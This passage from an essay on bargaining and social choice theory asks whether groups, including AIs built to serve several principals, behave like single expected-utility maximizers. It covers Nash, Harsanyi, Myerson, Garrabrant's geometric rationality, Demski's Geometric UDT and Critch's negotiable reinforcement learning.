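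An example from a 2021 paper by Pearce shows the appeal of the wider scale. Four kindergarten children prefer policy x to policy y because each would get 1,001 toys instead of 1,000. The fifth prefers y, which would cure her fatal illness. If x and y are the only options on the scale, each child's preference counts equally and x wins by four to one. But if the scale also includes outcomes in which the other children die, an extra toy counts for almost nothing.

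In the bargaining example, the highest utilities available in either problem are 2 for party 1 and 1 for party 2, so a scale that covers both problems counts party 2's utility twice as heavily as party 1's in both. The parties then expect utilities of 0.93 and 0.80. This is efficient, but party 1 would rather bargain separately and expect 1.06. Treutlein raises the related objection that choosing weights by putting everyone's utilities on a standard scale may leave some parties worse off than no compromise at all. He prefers to derive the weights from a bargaining solution.

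### Agreeing before or after the uncertainty resolves

Under Nash's rule, planning ahead and waiting led to different results. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, asked which rules give the parties the same expected utilities whether they apply the rule beforehand to the set of all plans or wait and apply it to the problem they actually face. He proved that a rule that meets this condition, called linearity, and makes Pareto-optimal choices must be utilitarian, meaning it maximizes a weighted sum of utilities with the same weights in every problem.

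The trade between the round and stretched problems shows why. Suppose a linear rule used different weights in two problems with smoothly curved frontiers. Both parties could then gain on average if one conceded a little in the first problem and the other conceded a little in the second. But the plan a linear rule chooses is the average of the two separate agreements, so the plan would not be Pareto-optimal.

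Utilitarian rules need a way to break ties when the frontier has a flat stretch, and some methods do not preserve linearity. Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) show that, for two parties, the linear rules that satisfy a weak form of Pareto-optimality are exactly the utilitarian rules with "egalitarian tie-breaking".

Myerson's theorem comes closest to proving premise 3, but it shows that bargainers have fixed weights only by assuming that the timing of their agreement never matters. Nash's conditions give no reason to expect timing not to matter. This linearity condition also conflicts with his condition on utility scales, which makes party 1's weight halve when its stakes double. In *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency*, Baris (2018) keeps the scale condition and replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weaker form of linearity, which gives the relative utilitarian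 solution. Timing still matters under this solution when the stakes differ. Its weights are 1 to 1 in the round problem and 1 to 2 in the stretched one, but 2 to 3 for a plan that covers both.

Myerson's second theorem uses a weaker condition: agreeing early may help people but must never hurt anyone. The only rules that satisfy this condition along with Pareto-optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives are utilitarian rules and egalitarian ones, which equalize the parties' gains on some fixed scale. Nash's solution is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, so agreeing early under his rule must sometimes hurt someone.

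For example, suppose there is an even chance that the only deal available will be worth 1 to party 1 and 0.2 to party 2. Otherwise, they will divide a pie worth 1 in total. If they wait to bargain until they know which case they face, party 1 expects 0.75 and party 2 expects 0.35. If they instead apply Nash's rule to the whole plan in advance, with (0, 0) as the disagreement point, each expects 0.55. Under that plan, if there is a pie to divide, party 1 gets only a tenth of it, because it had an even chance of receiving the deal that favors it.

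Party 1 would refuse to negotiate early on those terms. If the early talks fail, the parties can still bargain later, so the correct disagreement point is (0.75, 0.35). No plan is better for both parties than this, so they have nothing to gain from an early agreement. In the round and stretched problems, waiting gives 1.06 and 0.71, and an early agreement can give both parties more. If they use these values as the disagreement point for their plan, the weights are about 0.66 to 1 and the expected utilities still round to 1.08 and 0.72. Self-interested parties therefore have a reason to adopt common weights whenever separate bargains would be wasteful.

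### Outside options and threats

Changing the disagreement point can change the weights even when the menu stays the same. Suppose party 1 in the round problem receives an outside offer, so that it would get 0.5 instead of nothing if the talks failed. Nash's rule then selects (0.84, 0.54) instead of the even split, and the weights change from 1:1 to about 1.57:1. The group's ranking of these two outcomes also reverses, because the even split had the larger product of gains under the old disagreement point and (0.84, 0.54) has the larger product under the new one. The consistent ranking that Peters and Wakker derive from Nash's solution therefore holds only while the disagreement point stays fixed.

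In some conflicts the disagreement point depends on the feasible set. Esteban and Sákovics, in *Endogenous bargaining power*, model parties who would fight over the available outcomes if they failed to agree, and who negotiate with the result of that fight in mind. In such a model, removing an option that nobody would have chosen may change who would win the fight, and so change the agreement.

Parties can also try to worsen the disagreement point. In 1953 Nash extended his theory to a game in which each player first commits to a threat that he will carry out if the talks fail. A threat can help the player who makes it if carrying it out would hurt the other player more than it would hurt him.

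Suppose that without an agreement each party in the round problem would do what is best for itself, giving them 0.5 and 0.65. Nash's rule would then lead to about (0.64, 0.77). But if party 1 can commit to a destructive response that would leave them with −0.1 and −0.5, the agreement becomes (0.78, 0.62). Party 1 never has to carry out the threat, yet party 2 ends up with less than the 0.65 it would have had if each had just pursued its own interests. Treutlein proves that, in general, threats can leave a party worse off than in a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only his own action. He also shows that in groups of three or more, some members can sometimes do better by leaving Nash's agreement together and cooperating among themselves.

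Fixed weights would remove the incentive to make threats over later decisions, because a group that maximizes a fixed weighted sum ignores what would happen if its members disagreed. But the parties still have to agree on the weights at the start. A threat made then is more valuable than one made over a single decision, because it affects every later decision.

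## Fairness, coin tosses and the independence axiom

Premise 4 is that the group treats lotteries as an expected-utility maximizer does. Parties who have agreed on fixed weights may still not want this, because an expected-utility maximizer never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes, and people who want to be fair to each other often do.

### Dividing a cake

Suppose Alice and Bob let an agent divide a cake between them by maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities, and each values cake in proportion to how much they get. Whoever has the larger weight gets the whole cake. If the weights are equal, every division has the same sum, so any small difference decides the outcome. For example, if Bob's slice would lose a crumb on the way to his plate, Alice gets everything. Alice and Bob would like half each, or at least a fair coin toss for the whole cake, but whatever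 the weights, the agent ranks giving one of them the whole cake at least as high as either option.

The problem disappears if extra cake is worth less to someone who already has plenty. When each person's utility is the square root of their share, equal weights give an even split, and weights of 2 to 1 give a split of 80 to 20.

Even people who do value cake in proportion may be happy with equal weights, because they don't mind risk. Suppose that on half the days a batch of dough makes one cake to Alice's taste or 0.9 of a cake to Bob's, and on the other days it is the other way round. If they divide the dough evenly every day, each gets an average of 0.475 of a cake a day. An agent with equal weights gives all the dough to whoever gets more cake out of it that day, which raises each person's average to 0.5. Alice gets no cake on half the days, but she is better off by her own standards.

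This defence works because neither person knows in advance who will get the cake. It does not help when there is only one decision and both know how the agent will make it.

### Two AIs that need most of the universe

*Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (Dai, 2008) describes a decision of this kind, faced by two AIs. One wants only paperclips and the other wants only staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60 per cent of the accessible universe becomes its own product, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and both fail if they fight a ruinous war or convert half the universe each. They consider merging into a successor that would maximize a weighted sum of their utilities.

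Suppose the successor would have a 90 per cent chance of reaching the paperclip target if it pursued that goal, and an 89 per cent chance of reaching the staple target if it pursued that one. With equal weights it would make paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge if it knew these odds. With a slightly larger weight on staples, the successor would make staples and the paperclip AI would refuse. A fair coin toss between the two goals would give the AIs expected utilities of 0.45 and 0.445, which both might accept if the alternative were war. But no choice of weights would make the successor rank the toss above both goals. Dai concluded that two rational AIs may be willing to merge only into an irrational one, and that we should not expect standard decision theory to constrain AIs.

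A simple reply is that the AIs can first toss a coin they both trust and then build a maximizer for the winner. The same reply worked for merging systems on a straight stretch of the frontier. The coin need not be fair. If war would give the paperclip AI a 50 per cent chance of success and the staple AI a 20 per cent chance, both would prefer to war a coin that gave paperclips any chance from 56 to 77 per cent.

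Once the coin lands, even the most ambitious reading of convergence holds for the successor, because it maximizes one fixed utility function in everything it does. That reading does not hold for the pair that agreed to the toss. They strictly preferred a lottery to both of its prizes, so no utility function over the two goals describes their choice. Their bargaining also set only the odds of the toss, and the outcome determined the successor's utility function.

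The reply also depends on handing over everything at once, and the loser of the toss has an obvious reason to back out. A married couple cannot hand over everything at once. They keep facing new decisions, and each time they have to ask whether fairness calls for a toss.

### Diamond's objection to Harsanyi

Economists knew of this difficulty long before anyone discussed merging AIs. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group satisfies independence. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that independence may be reasonable for one person's choices but not for a society's.

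His point applies to the parents who have one treat and two children. Suppose they think it equally good for their daughter or their son to have it. If each of these outcomes is mixed with an even chance that the daughter gets the treat, the first mixture gives it to her for certain and the second is a fair coin toss. Independence requires the parents to find the mixtures equally good, since they found the original outcomes equally good. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives both people a chance. Once the coin has landed, one child has the treat and the other has nothing, just as if the parents had simply chosen, so the value the toss adds lies in how they reached the outcome.

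Parents who are indifferent can toss a coin to break the tie without violating any axiom. They violate independence only if they strictly prefer the toss, which implies that they would give something up for it. One test is whether they would still toss the coin if doing so carried a small chance of dropping the treat down a drain.

### Multiplying expected utilities

A group that ranks lotteries by the product of its members' expected utilities can give up a lot of expected utility for a fair coin toss. Suppose one option gives Alice and Bob utilities of 10 and 1, another gives them 1 and 10, and getting nothing is worth 0 to each. The product is 10 for either option. A fair toss between them gives each person an expected utility of 5.5, so the product is 30.25. The group would prefer the toss even if it came with a 40 per cent chance that both got nothing, because each person's expected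 utility would then be 3.3 and the product would be 10.89. A group that added the utilities with equal weights would score both options and the safe toss at 11, and would refuse the risky toss because it scores only 6.6.

The violation depends on whether the group averages or multiplies first. If it multiplied the utilities within each outcome and then averaged the products, the toss would score 10, the same as its prizes. The group would then have an ordinary utility function, the product, and would satisfy independence. The group prefers the toss only when it averages each person's utility first and then multiplies. Even then it doesn't always prefer a lottery, since John and David's product was higher for pepperoni than for any lottery between pepperoni and anchovy.

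Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agency, generalizes this way of ranking lotteries in an account he calls geometric rationality. A geometrically rational agent has one or more utility functions, each with values between 0 and 1, and a weight for each function, with the weights adding up to 1. To evaluate a lottery, the agent calculates its expected utility under each function, raises each expected utility to the power of that function's weight, and multiplies the results. An agent with a single utility function is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer. An agent with two equally weighted functions ranks lotteries by the product of the two expected utilities, as Alice and Bob did. Garrabrant accepts that such agents violate independence, and he thinks the axiom is at fault. He applies the account to couples and to individuals with several kinds of wishes.

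### Atlanta, Boston or California

In his main example, another married couple, Alice and Bob, must decide where to live for the rest of their lives. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so if these are the only options they will move to Boston.

Then Bob hears of a job in California. He will learn next week whether he has it, and they put the chance at 80 per cent. California would be much better for Bob than either city, and for Alice it would be about as good as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job. They also agree that if he doesn't, they will move to Atlanta, because Bob already gains so much from the plan as a whole.

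Garrabrant gives no numbers, but the following utilities fit. Alice's are 3 for Atlanta and 2 for either Boston or California, and Bob's are 2 for Atlanta, 4 for Boston and 10 for California.

| Option | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Boston | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.4 | 18.5 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.8 | 17.6 |

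The couple ranks Boston above Atlanta. But when each option is mixed with the same 80 per cent chance of California, they rank the plan with Atlanta above the plan with Boston. The independence axiom forbids this reversal. It happens for the same reason the weights changed under Nash's rule. The more Bob expects to get, the less each further unit of his utility counts in the product.

### The money pump and the plan

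The standard objection to such a couple's preferences is that a trader can exploit them. Suppose they plan to move to Boston if the job falls through. The trader offers to replace Boston with Atlanta in the plan for a penny, and they accept because the plan with Atlanta scores 18.5 and the plan with Boston 17.6. A week later Bob learns that he hasn't got the job. The couple now compares only the two remaining cities. Boston scores 8 and Atlanta 6, so they pay another penny to switch back, which leaves them with their original plan and two pennies poorer.

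Garrabrant replies that the couple would not pay the second penny, because Boston looks better only if they forget about California. Bob had an 80 per cent chance of something he wanted very much, and moving to Atlanta if it fell through was Alice's share of the bargain, so they are content to go there. In decision theory terms, they are "updateless", meaning they choose a whole policy in advance and do not revise it when they learn which possibility is real.

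The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent who always carries out her plans, and who at each stage considers only what can still happen, has to satisfy independence. This reply gives up the second condition, since the couple carry out their plans but still consider what might have happened. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this as "resolute choice". Its critics object that it requires people to act against their current preferences because of outcomes that are no longer possible. Alternatively, the couple could foresee that they would switch to Boston and adopt that plan from the start. They would then pay the trader nothing, but they would be following a plan they rank lower.

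Hammond's result doesn't show that violating independence must cost a group money, because this trader can't exploit a group that can stick to its plans.

A couple that sticks to its plan also looks much like an expected-utility maximizer. With the reciprocals of 2.2 and 8.4 (about 0.45 and 0.12) as weights, the weighted sum is highest for California if the job comes through and for Atlanta if it does not. A single utility function could explain everything an observer saw this couple do in carrying out the plan. To find the violation, the observer would have to compare them with a couple who had the same tastes but no prospect of California, and who moved to Boston. So premise 4 can hold within a plan even when it fails between plans.

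Garrabrant goes further. Suppose the couple accepted the job in California without discussing what they would do otherwise, and the employer's money then disappeared. He thinks they might still choose Atlanta, because they would have agreed to it if they had considered the possibility. This is harder to accept, since Bob can reasonably ask which imaginary conversation should bind him. If they had talked before he heard of the job, when it seemed very unlikely, they would have settled on Boston.

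### Describing the outcomes more finely

Perhaps the couple did not violate independence, because living in Atlanta is a different outcome from living in Atlanta after missing a chance of California. If the description of each outcome includes whether Bob gets the job, one utility function can justify the plan. For example, the couple could use Bob's utilities if he gets the job and Alice's if he does not. The plan to choose California if possible and Atlanta otherwise then has the highest expected utility. Similarly, the parents can treat "our son gets the treat after a fair toss" as better than "our son gets the treat because we said so".

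But this method can justify anything. For any policy, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* constructs a utility function over complete histories that awards 1 each time the agent does what the policy prescribes and 0 each time it does anything else. The policy maximizes this function. So if we can describe outcomes as finely as we like, every group converges on a utility function, even a group that fails to agree on anything.

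A sensible restriction is to distinguish two outcomes only if some member cares about the difference. If Alice would feel cheated in Boston after supporting Bob's hopes of California, her utility for Boston is lower in that case, and the couple can choose Atlanta without violating independence. Many real cases are probably like this. But in Garrabrant's example neither person minds how they came to live where they do, so the distinction matters only to the couple's joint ranking. A function that ranks outcomes by Bob's preferences in one case and Alice's in the other is then a weighted sum whose weights change with circumstances. If the job came through and the couple used this function to choose between two Californian towns, they would choose the one Bob liked slightly more, however much Alice preferred the other, and so miss a chance to benefit her greatly at little loss to him.

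### Side payments

Economists are more likely to object that the plan with Atlanta is inefficient. Suppose Bob can transfer utility to Alice one for one by paying for things she wants. They could then agree that they will move to Boston if he doesn't get the job, and that he will transfer 0.4 to her if he does. Alice's expected utility would be 2.32 and Bob's 8.48, compared with 2.2 and 8.4 under the plan with Atlanta.

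If people can always make such transfers at a fixed rate, they do best by choosing the option with the highest total at that rate and settling fairness through the payments. Their choices then maximize a single weighted sum, and independence holds. Garrabrant chose a decision so large that nobody could easily compensate the loser, so the objection doesn't defeat his example, but the example only covers decisions of that kind. Premise 4 should be a good approximation for business partners who divide profits in cash, and a worse one for parents deciding which child gets a kidney.

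### Whether a group's rule is a preference

Another objection is that a rule like maximizing the product is an institution rather than a preference. Groups vote, take turns or draw lots because members might lie or because nobody has time to work out the best compromise, and many of these rules would look odd in a person. On this view, treating such a rule as a preference encourages people to reject expected-utility theory for the wrong reasons. Its defenders add that, by Harsanyi's theorem, only a weighted sum has the properties we expect of preferences while also respecting the members' unanimous wishes.

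Garrabrant asks why Bob can have preferences and the couple cannot, when Bob also has to balance conflicting wishes. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but the question about convergence doesn't depend on whether we use the word "preferences" for couples. If only rankings that satisfy independence count as group preferences, premise 4 is true by definition and gives us no information about how groups behave. A couple that maximizes the product is predictable whatever we call its rule, but predictions based on a fixed weighted sum would sometimes be wrong.

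### Fair choices that leave everyone worse off

The most damaging objection comes from a debate in ethics. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more when the person who receives it is worse off. The "ex-ante" version considers each person's expected well-being, before the outcome of chance is known. It applies a function that rises ever more slowly to each person's expected well-being and adds up the results. If the function is the logarithm and utility measures well-being, maximizing this sum is the same as maximizing the product, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms.

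Gustafsson has argued that such a view can recommend a series of choices that lowers everyone's expectations. His argument also applies to the product. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a utility of 10, and a coin toss decides which of two opportunities they are offered. One would give Alice 16 and Bob 6, and the other would give Alice 6 and Bob 16. After the toss, the couple turns down either opportunity because the product of their utilities would fall from 100 to 96. Each therefore ends up with 10, but if they had always taken the opportunity, each would have expected 11.

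This is worse than losing pennies to a trader, because it can happen without anyone setting a trap. Resolute choice can again avoid this. Before the toss, the couple can plan to take whichever opportunity comes up, which has a product of 121, and then keep to the plan. But the plan picks the option with the higher sum each time, 22 instead of 20, so planning ahead leads back to fixed weights, as it did in the round and stretched problems.

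Gustafsson raises two difficulties for resolute prioritarians. The first is that they need to say from which moment they calculate everyone's expectations, and any choice seems arbitrary. If they chose the start of a person's life, different people would use different moments and could together make everyone worse off again. The beginning of time doesn't work either, because many people might never have existed and so had no expectations then. The second difficulty is that a resolute prioritarian sometimes knowingly passes over the worse-off person. For example, when the coin favours Alice, the plan raises her to 16 and leaves Bob with 6.

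Bargainers can answer both more easily than moral theorists can. The natural moment for them is when they made their agreement, which they did to improve their own prospects, so Bob accepted the risk of getting 6. But this answer is available only to groups that actually made an agreement, not to a couple that appeals to one they would have made.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski (2025), in *Geometric UDT*, takes inspiration from Garrabrant but applies the product only once, to the choice of a whole policy. UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent picks the policy that looks best before it has observed anything. The parties in Demski's proposal are hypotheses about what people value, and the agent is a powerful AI that has to learn which of them is true.

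Suppose that people value either puppies or rainbows, with even odds. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The AI will find out which is true within seconds of starting. Making whatever people turn out to want has an expected utility of 95, compared with 50 for always making rainbows and 45 for always making puppies. An updateless AI therefore learns what people want and provides it.

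The result changes if utility under each hypothesis also depends on what the AI would have done had the other been true. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". If puppies matter, they now matter equally in the actual world and the counterfactual one. Always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies, which gives an expected utility of 100. Making whatever people turn out to want still gives 95, so the AI will fill the universe with rainbows even after learning that people love puppies.

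To prevent this, the hypotheses bargain. The disagreement point is what each would get from an AI that simply updated on the evidence, and the AI follows the policy with the largest product of gains over that point. In this example the disagreement point is 90 for puppies and 100 for rainbows. The two extreme policies give 180 and 0, or 0 and 200, and the disagreement point lies on the straight line between them, so neither hypothesis can gain unless the other loses. The AI therefore still provides what people turn out to want. In other cases the hypotheses could make trades that benefit both, but neither would accept a policy that ignored it.

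Demski says his proposal, unlike Garrabrant's, is consistent with the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The chosen policy is Pareto-optimal, so it maximizes expected utility under some probabilities for the hypotheses, though not the ones the AI actually assigns. In the example, the probability of puppies would have to be about 53 per cent instead of 50. But then every policy on the line has the same expected utility, about 95. The altered probabilities therefore allow the fair policy but don't single it out, and the same was true of equal weights in the cake example.

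It is debatable whether the AI should want this fairness. In the discussion of the post, a critic argued that if both hypotheses really are indifferent about which world they get their way in, the AI should make rainbows, because they are easier to make. Demski answered that people have true values but are unsure what they are, and that a policy that serves those values whatever they are is better than gambling on one guess.

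He also points out a technical weakness. If two hypotheses are exact opposites, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the product of their gains can never rise above zero. The rule then scores the disagreement point the same as policies that would help every other hypothesis. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, which he expects to be common with machine learning, no policy improves on the disagreement point for all of them. He suggests that the AI might then have to bargain only among a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the true one.

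## Members who differ in beliefs or in patience

Premise 5 is that the members share probabilities and discount rates. Until now John and David have disagreed only about what they want. If they also disagree about what will happen, or about how much next year matters compared with today, an efficient agreement gives each of them more say at some times than at others. This happens even if they fix the weights once and never bargain again.

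### A bet on the weather

Suppose John thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8 and David thinks it is 0.2. Both value money in proportion to the amount. They agree that David will pay John $10 if it rains and John will pay David $10 if it doesn't. Each man expects to gain 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = $6 by his own probabilities. An agreement without such a bet is not Pareto-optimal, because adding the bet raises both men's expected utility.

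Now suppose the pair maximizes expected utility as one agent, with a probability of 0.5 for rain and equal weights on the two men's utilities. This agent puts no value on the bet, since whatever one man wins the other loses. If a friend charged each man $1 to hold the stakes, the agent would turn the bet down, although each man would still expect to gain $5.

Choosing a different probability doesn't solve the problem. If the pair respects unanimity and gives John's wishes any weight, it has to accept gambles that affect only John exactly when he would. John would risk losing up to $4 if it stays dry to win $1 if it rains, and the pair will set the same limit only if its own probability of rain is 0.8. But for gambles that affect only David, that probability has to be 0.2. The pair can avoid the contradiction only by giving one man's wishes a weight of zero, and then it adopts the other man's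 beliefs as well as his wishes.

In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser considered rules that derive a group's probabilities from its members' probabilities alone, and its utilities from their utilities alone. They proved that no such rule can always respect unanimity unless one member dictates. Ten years later Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed that the problem remains even if the two are not derived separately. If two people differ in both beliefs and utilities, the only expected-utility maximizers who agree with every strict preference they share are those two people. In 1995 Philippe Mongin proved similar results in Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, in which an agent's probabilities are inferred from her choices instead of taken as given.

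The proofs require that an outcome be worth the same to a person in every state of the world, and that the members' interests be separate enough, as they are when some gambles affect only one of them. The members must also differ in both beliefs and utilities. Two doctors who want the same thing for a patient, but disagree about a drug's chance of working, can adopt any probability between their own without overriding a preference they share. Two people who agree on all probabilities can use Harsanyi's weighted sum of their utilities.

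### Weights that follow the forecasts

If an efficient pair cannot be an expected-utility maximizer with a single probability for rain, we need another description of its behavior. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch 2017) gives one for two parties who build a machine to act for them both. The parties choose a policy, which specifies what the machine does after every possible sequence of observations. Each party judges the policy by its own beliefs and utility function. The machine can pick between policies at random before it starts, so the feasible set is convex and the separating-line argument applies. A Pareto-optimal policy therefore maximizes a weighted sum of the parties' expected utilities, where each expectation uses that party's own probabilities.

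For John and David with equal weights, this sum is

0.8 × John's utility if it rains + 0.2 × John's utility if it is dry + 0.2 × David's utility if it rains + 0.8 × David's utility if it is dry.

What the pair does in the rain affects only the first and third terms. So once it has rained, the plan requires them to maximize 0.8 times John's utility plus 0.2 times David's, although the two utilities had equal weights before the rain.

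Critch's theorem extends this to any number of decisions. At each point, a party's weight is its original weight multiplied by the probability that the party gave to everything the machine has observed, given the machine's actions. The machine must also judge how well an action would serve each party using that party's own beliefs, updated on the observations. If the parties share all their beliefs, they gave the observations the same probability, so the ratio of their weights never changes and the machine follows Harsanyi's formula.

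If John and David each repeat their own forecast every day, two wet days change the ratio of their weights to 16 to 1, and a wet day followed by a dry one brings it back to equality. Over ten days, eight of them wet, the ratio reaches 4,096 to 1. If John's forecasts are right, the pair ends up acting on very nearly a single utility function, John's. If it rains on half of all days, the ratio never settles. If both men learn from the weather until their forecasts agree, the weights stop moving, though usually at a different ratio from the one they started with.

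The shape of the members' utility functions determines how much they bet on their opinions. Because John and David value money in proportion to the amount, any difference in the weights gives all the money to one of them, and they would bet everything they had. Suppose instead that each man's utility is the square root of his money and they have $20 to divide. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, John gets $18.82 and David gets $1.18 when it rains, and they swap shares when it is dry. Each man then has an expected utility of 3.69, compared with 3.16 from an even split.

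In Critch's example, Alice and Bob's robot decides how much of a cake each of them gets. Each gets a utility of 20 from half the cake and 30 from the whole, and neither cares about its colour. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects a utility of 27, compared with 20 from an even split.

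No robot that keeps its weights fixed can match this. If Alice has less than a third of the total weight, Bob gets the cake whatever its colour. If she has between a third and two thirds, the robot cuts it in half, and if she has more, she gets it all. At exactly one third, the robot is indifferent between giving Bob the cake and cutting it in half, so the colour could break the tie, but Alice would still expect no more than 20. Under Critch's rule, her share of the weight rises to nine tenths when the cake looks red, which is enough for her to get all of it. If each of them had been only 60 per cent sure, her share would have risen to six tenths and the robot would have cut the cake in half. They would both prefer that too, since the bet would then be worth only 18 to each.

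Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, compare this behaviour to settling a bet on trivia. Alice and Bob may disagree about whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959, even though the answer doesn't affect anything either of them does. Once they bet $100 on it, whoever holds the money needs to know the answer. An efficient policy settles so many bets of this kind that the parties have no reason to add another.

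### One agent with a hidden coin

Critch proved the theorem with an imaginary coin, which also shows how far we can still describe the machine as a single agent. Suppose that before the start, a coin weighted by the parties' original weights decided which party was right about everything. If it chose party 1, the world works as party 1 believes and party 1's utility function is the correct one to maximize. If it chose party 2, party 2's beliefs and utility function are the correct ones. The machine never learns the result. The policy that maximizes expected utility in this imaginary situation is also Pareto-optimal for the real parties, and the shifting weights are the machine's updated probabilities for how the coin landed.

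The machine therefore has a kind of consistent goal, but only if we pretend that facts about the weather are evidence about whose wishes matter. Critch points out that many people think observation can answer moral questions. He suggests that if a person balanced several outlooks in this way, a shift of weight towards one of them might feel to her like discovering a moral truth.

The theorem also assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree, which Critch calls a critical assumption. People often disagree because they have seen different things, and then John should ask David what he knows before betting against him. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who started from the same probabilities can't disagree once their current opinions are common knowledge (everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on), even if they have since learned different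 things. So if people still disagree after open discussion, they either started from different probabilities or don't reason perfectly. When one party has useful information, Critch suggests, the other might give up some weight in exchange for it.

### A robot on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small agent on this principle in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. The agent moved around a grid representing a frozen lake on behalf of two imaginary principals. One wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that a fifth of its moves would send it to a neighbouring square it hadn't chosen.

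The researchers first put the agent in a world where every move succeeded. It headed for goal 2, in the top right corner, but after eight moves it turned and went to goal 1. The principal who expected slips had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8⁸, or about 0.17, and the other had given them a probability of 1, so the ratio of the weights had shifted about sixfold. In a world with slips, the agent's first move failed. The principal who expected no slips had ruled this out, so that principal's weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2.

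Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal would expect at each point on the agent's path, since a principal who expects nothing more from the agent may want to end the arrangement. They ran 100 simulations from each position, using the losing principal's beliefs about the ice. In the world without slips, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned towards the other goal, and then dropped sharply. In the world with slips, the first principal's expected reward collapsed after one move.

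This demonstration used one small environment and an agent designed to follow the theorem, so it isn't evidence of whether real parties would accept such an agent. It does show that the shift can be abrupt. For eight moves, an observer would have seen the agent pursuing goal 2, with no sign that it was about to abandon that goal.

### When a syndicate acts as one investor

Some groups whose members have different beliefs still choose investments as a single agent would. In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson studied syndicates, whose members invest together and divide the proceeds. He asked when a syndicate chooses its investments as if it had one probability for each event and one utility function for its total money.

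If a syndicate's members agree on the probabilities and divide each total efficiently with fixed weights, the syndicate always has a single utility function. Its utility for a given total is the largest weighted sum of the members' utilities that any division of that total can produce. For instance, if its two members both have square-root utilities, the syndicate's utility is proportional to the square root of the total, whatever their weights.

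A person's risk tolerance measures how large a gamble she is willing to take, and it may rise as she gets richer. If the members disagree about the probabilities, the syndicate still acts as one investor provided that every member's risk tolerance rises with wealth at the same rate.

The simplest case is a rate of zero, where getting richer has no effect on the gambles a person accepts. Suppose this is true of John and David, and each would only just accept a coin toss that wins him $10 or loses him $5. John puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and David puts it at 0.2. With equal weights, it is efficient for them to make a side bet of about $7.20 on rain and divide everything else evenly. They then choose joint investments as if they were one investor who thinks the chance of rain is 0.5 and can tolerate twice as much risk as either man. If John could tolerate twice as much risk as David, that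 investor's probability would be 0.61, because the more tolerant member's opinion counts for more.

Wilson's result doesn't contradict the impossibility results, because the syndicate's utility function covers only the total. The joint investments alone look like the choices of a single agent with fixed beliefs about the weather, but the side bet shows that the men's weights change when it rains.

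The condition on risk tolerance is restrictive. If John's tolerance stayed the same as he got richer and David's rose, David's forecast would count for more in large ventures than in small ones, and no single probability would fit ventures of every size. Even when the condition holds, the syndicate's probability can depend on the weights set by the bargain. With square-root utilities and equal weights, John and David would invest as if the chance of rain were 0.5, but with weights of 2 to 1 in John's favour they would invest as if it were 0.64.

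### Utilities that depend on the weather

The impossibility results assume that the weather doesn't change what an outcome is worth. Without this assumption, the pair can again be described as maximizing expected utility, with a probability of 0.5 for rain and a utility function that counts John's utility four times as much as David's when it rains and a quarter as much when it is dry. Maximizing the expected value of this function gives exactly the plan John and David agreed on.

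A probability of 0.9 would fit the pair's choices equally well if we scaled down the rainy-day utilities and scaled up the dry-day ones to compensate, so we can no longer infer the pair's beliefs from its choices. Economists usually accept utilities that depend on the state of the world when a person has some reason to care about that state. For example, someone who owns an umbrella values it more in the rain. But neither John nor David gets more out of $10 on a wet day.

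This method has more content than describing outcomes so finely that any behaviour maximizes something. In each kind of weather, the function must still be a weighted sum of the men's utilities, with weights that follow from their forecasts. An observer who knew the forecasts could test this, but a single function fitted to last month's orders would be wrong as soon as the weather changed. State-dependent utility therefore restores the mathematical form of a single agent, but not the fixed trade-off between members that the ambitious reading of convergence needs.

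### Agreement for opposite reasons

Another reply is that a group has no duty to respect unanimous preferences that rest on contradictory beliefs. Mongin called this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". John and David both want the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong about the chance of rain, and at least one of them must have a poor estimate.

Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler made the same objection in 2004. In their example, two men agree to fight a duel because each is confident that he will win. Their shared preference would be a strange reason for a third person to conclude that the duel is a good thing. They proposed that a group should respect unanimity only in choices that depend on events whose probabilities all the members agree on. They showed that a group can meet this weaker requirement and still maximize expected utility, using a utility function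 that combines the members' utilities and a probability that combines their probabilities. The pair with a probability of 0.5 and equal weights is such a group. Its refusal to pay $2 in fees for a bet looks sensible, because its members together would be certain to lose $2.

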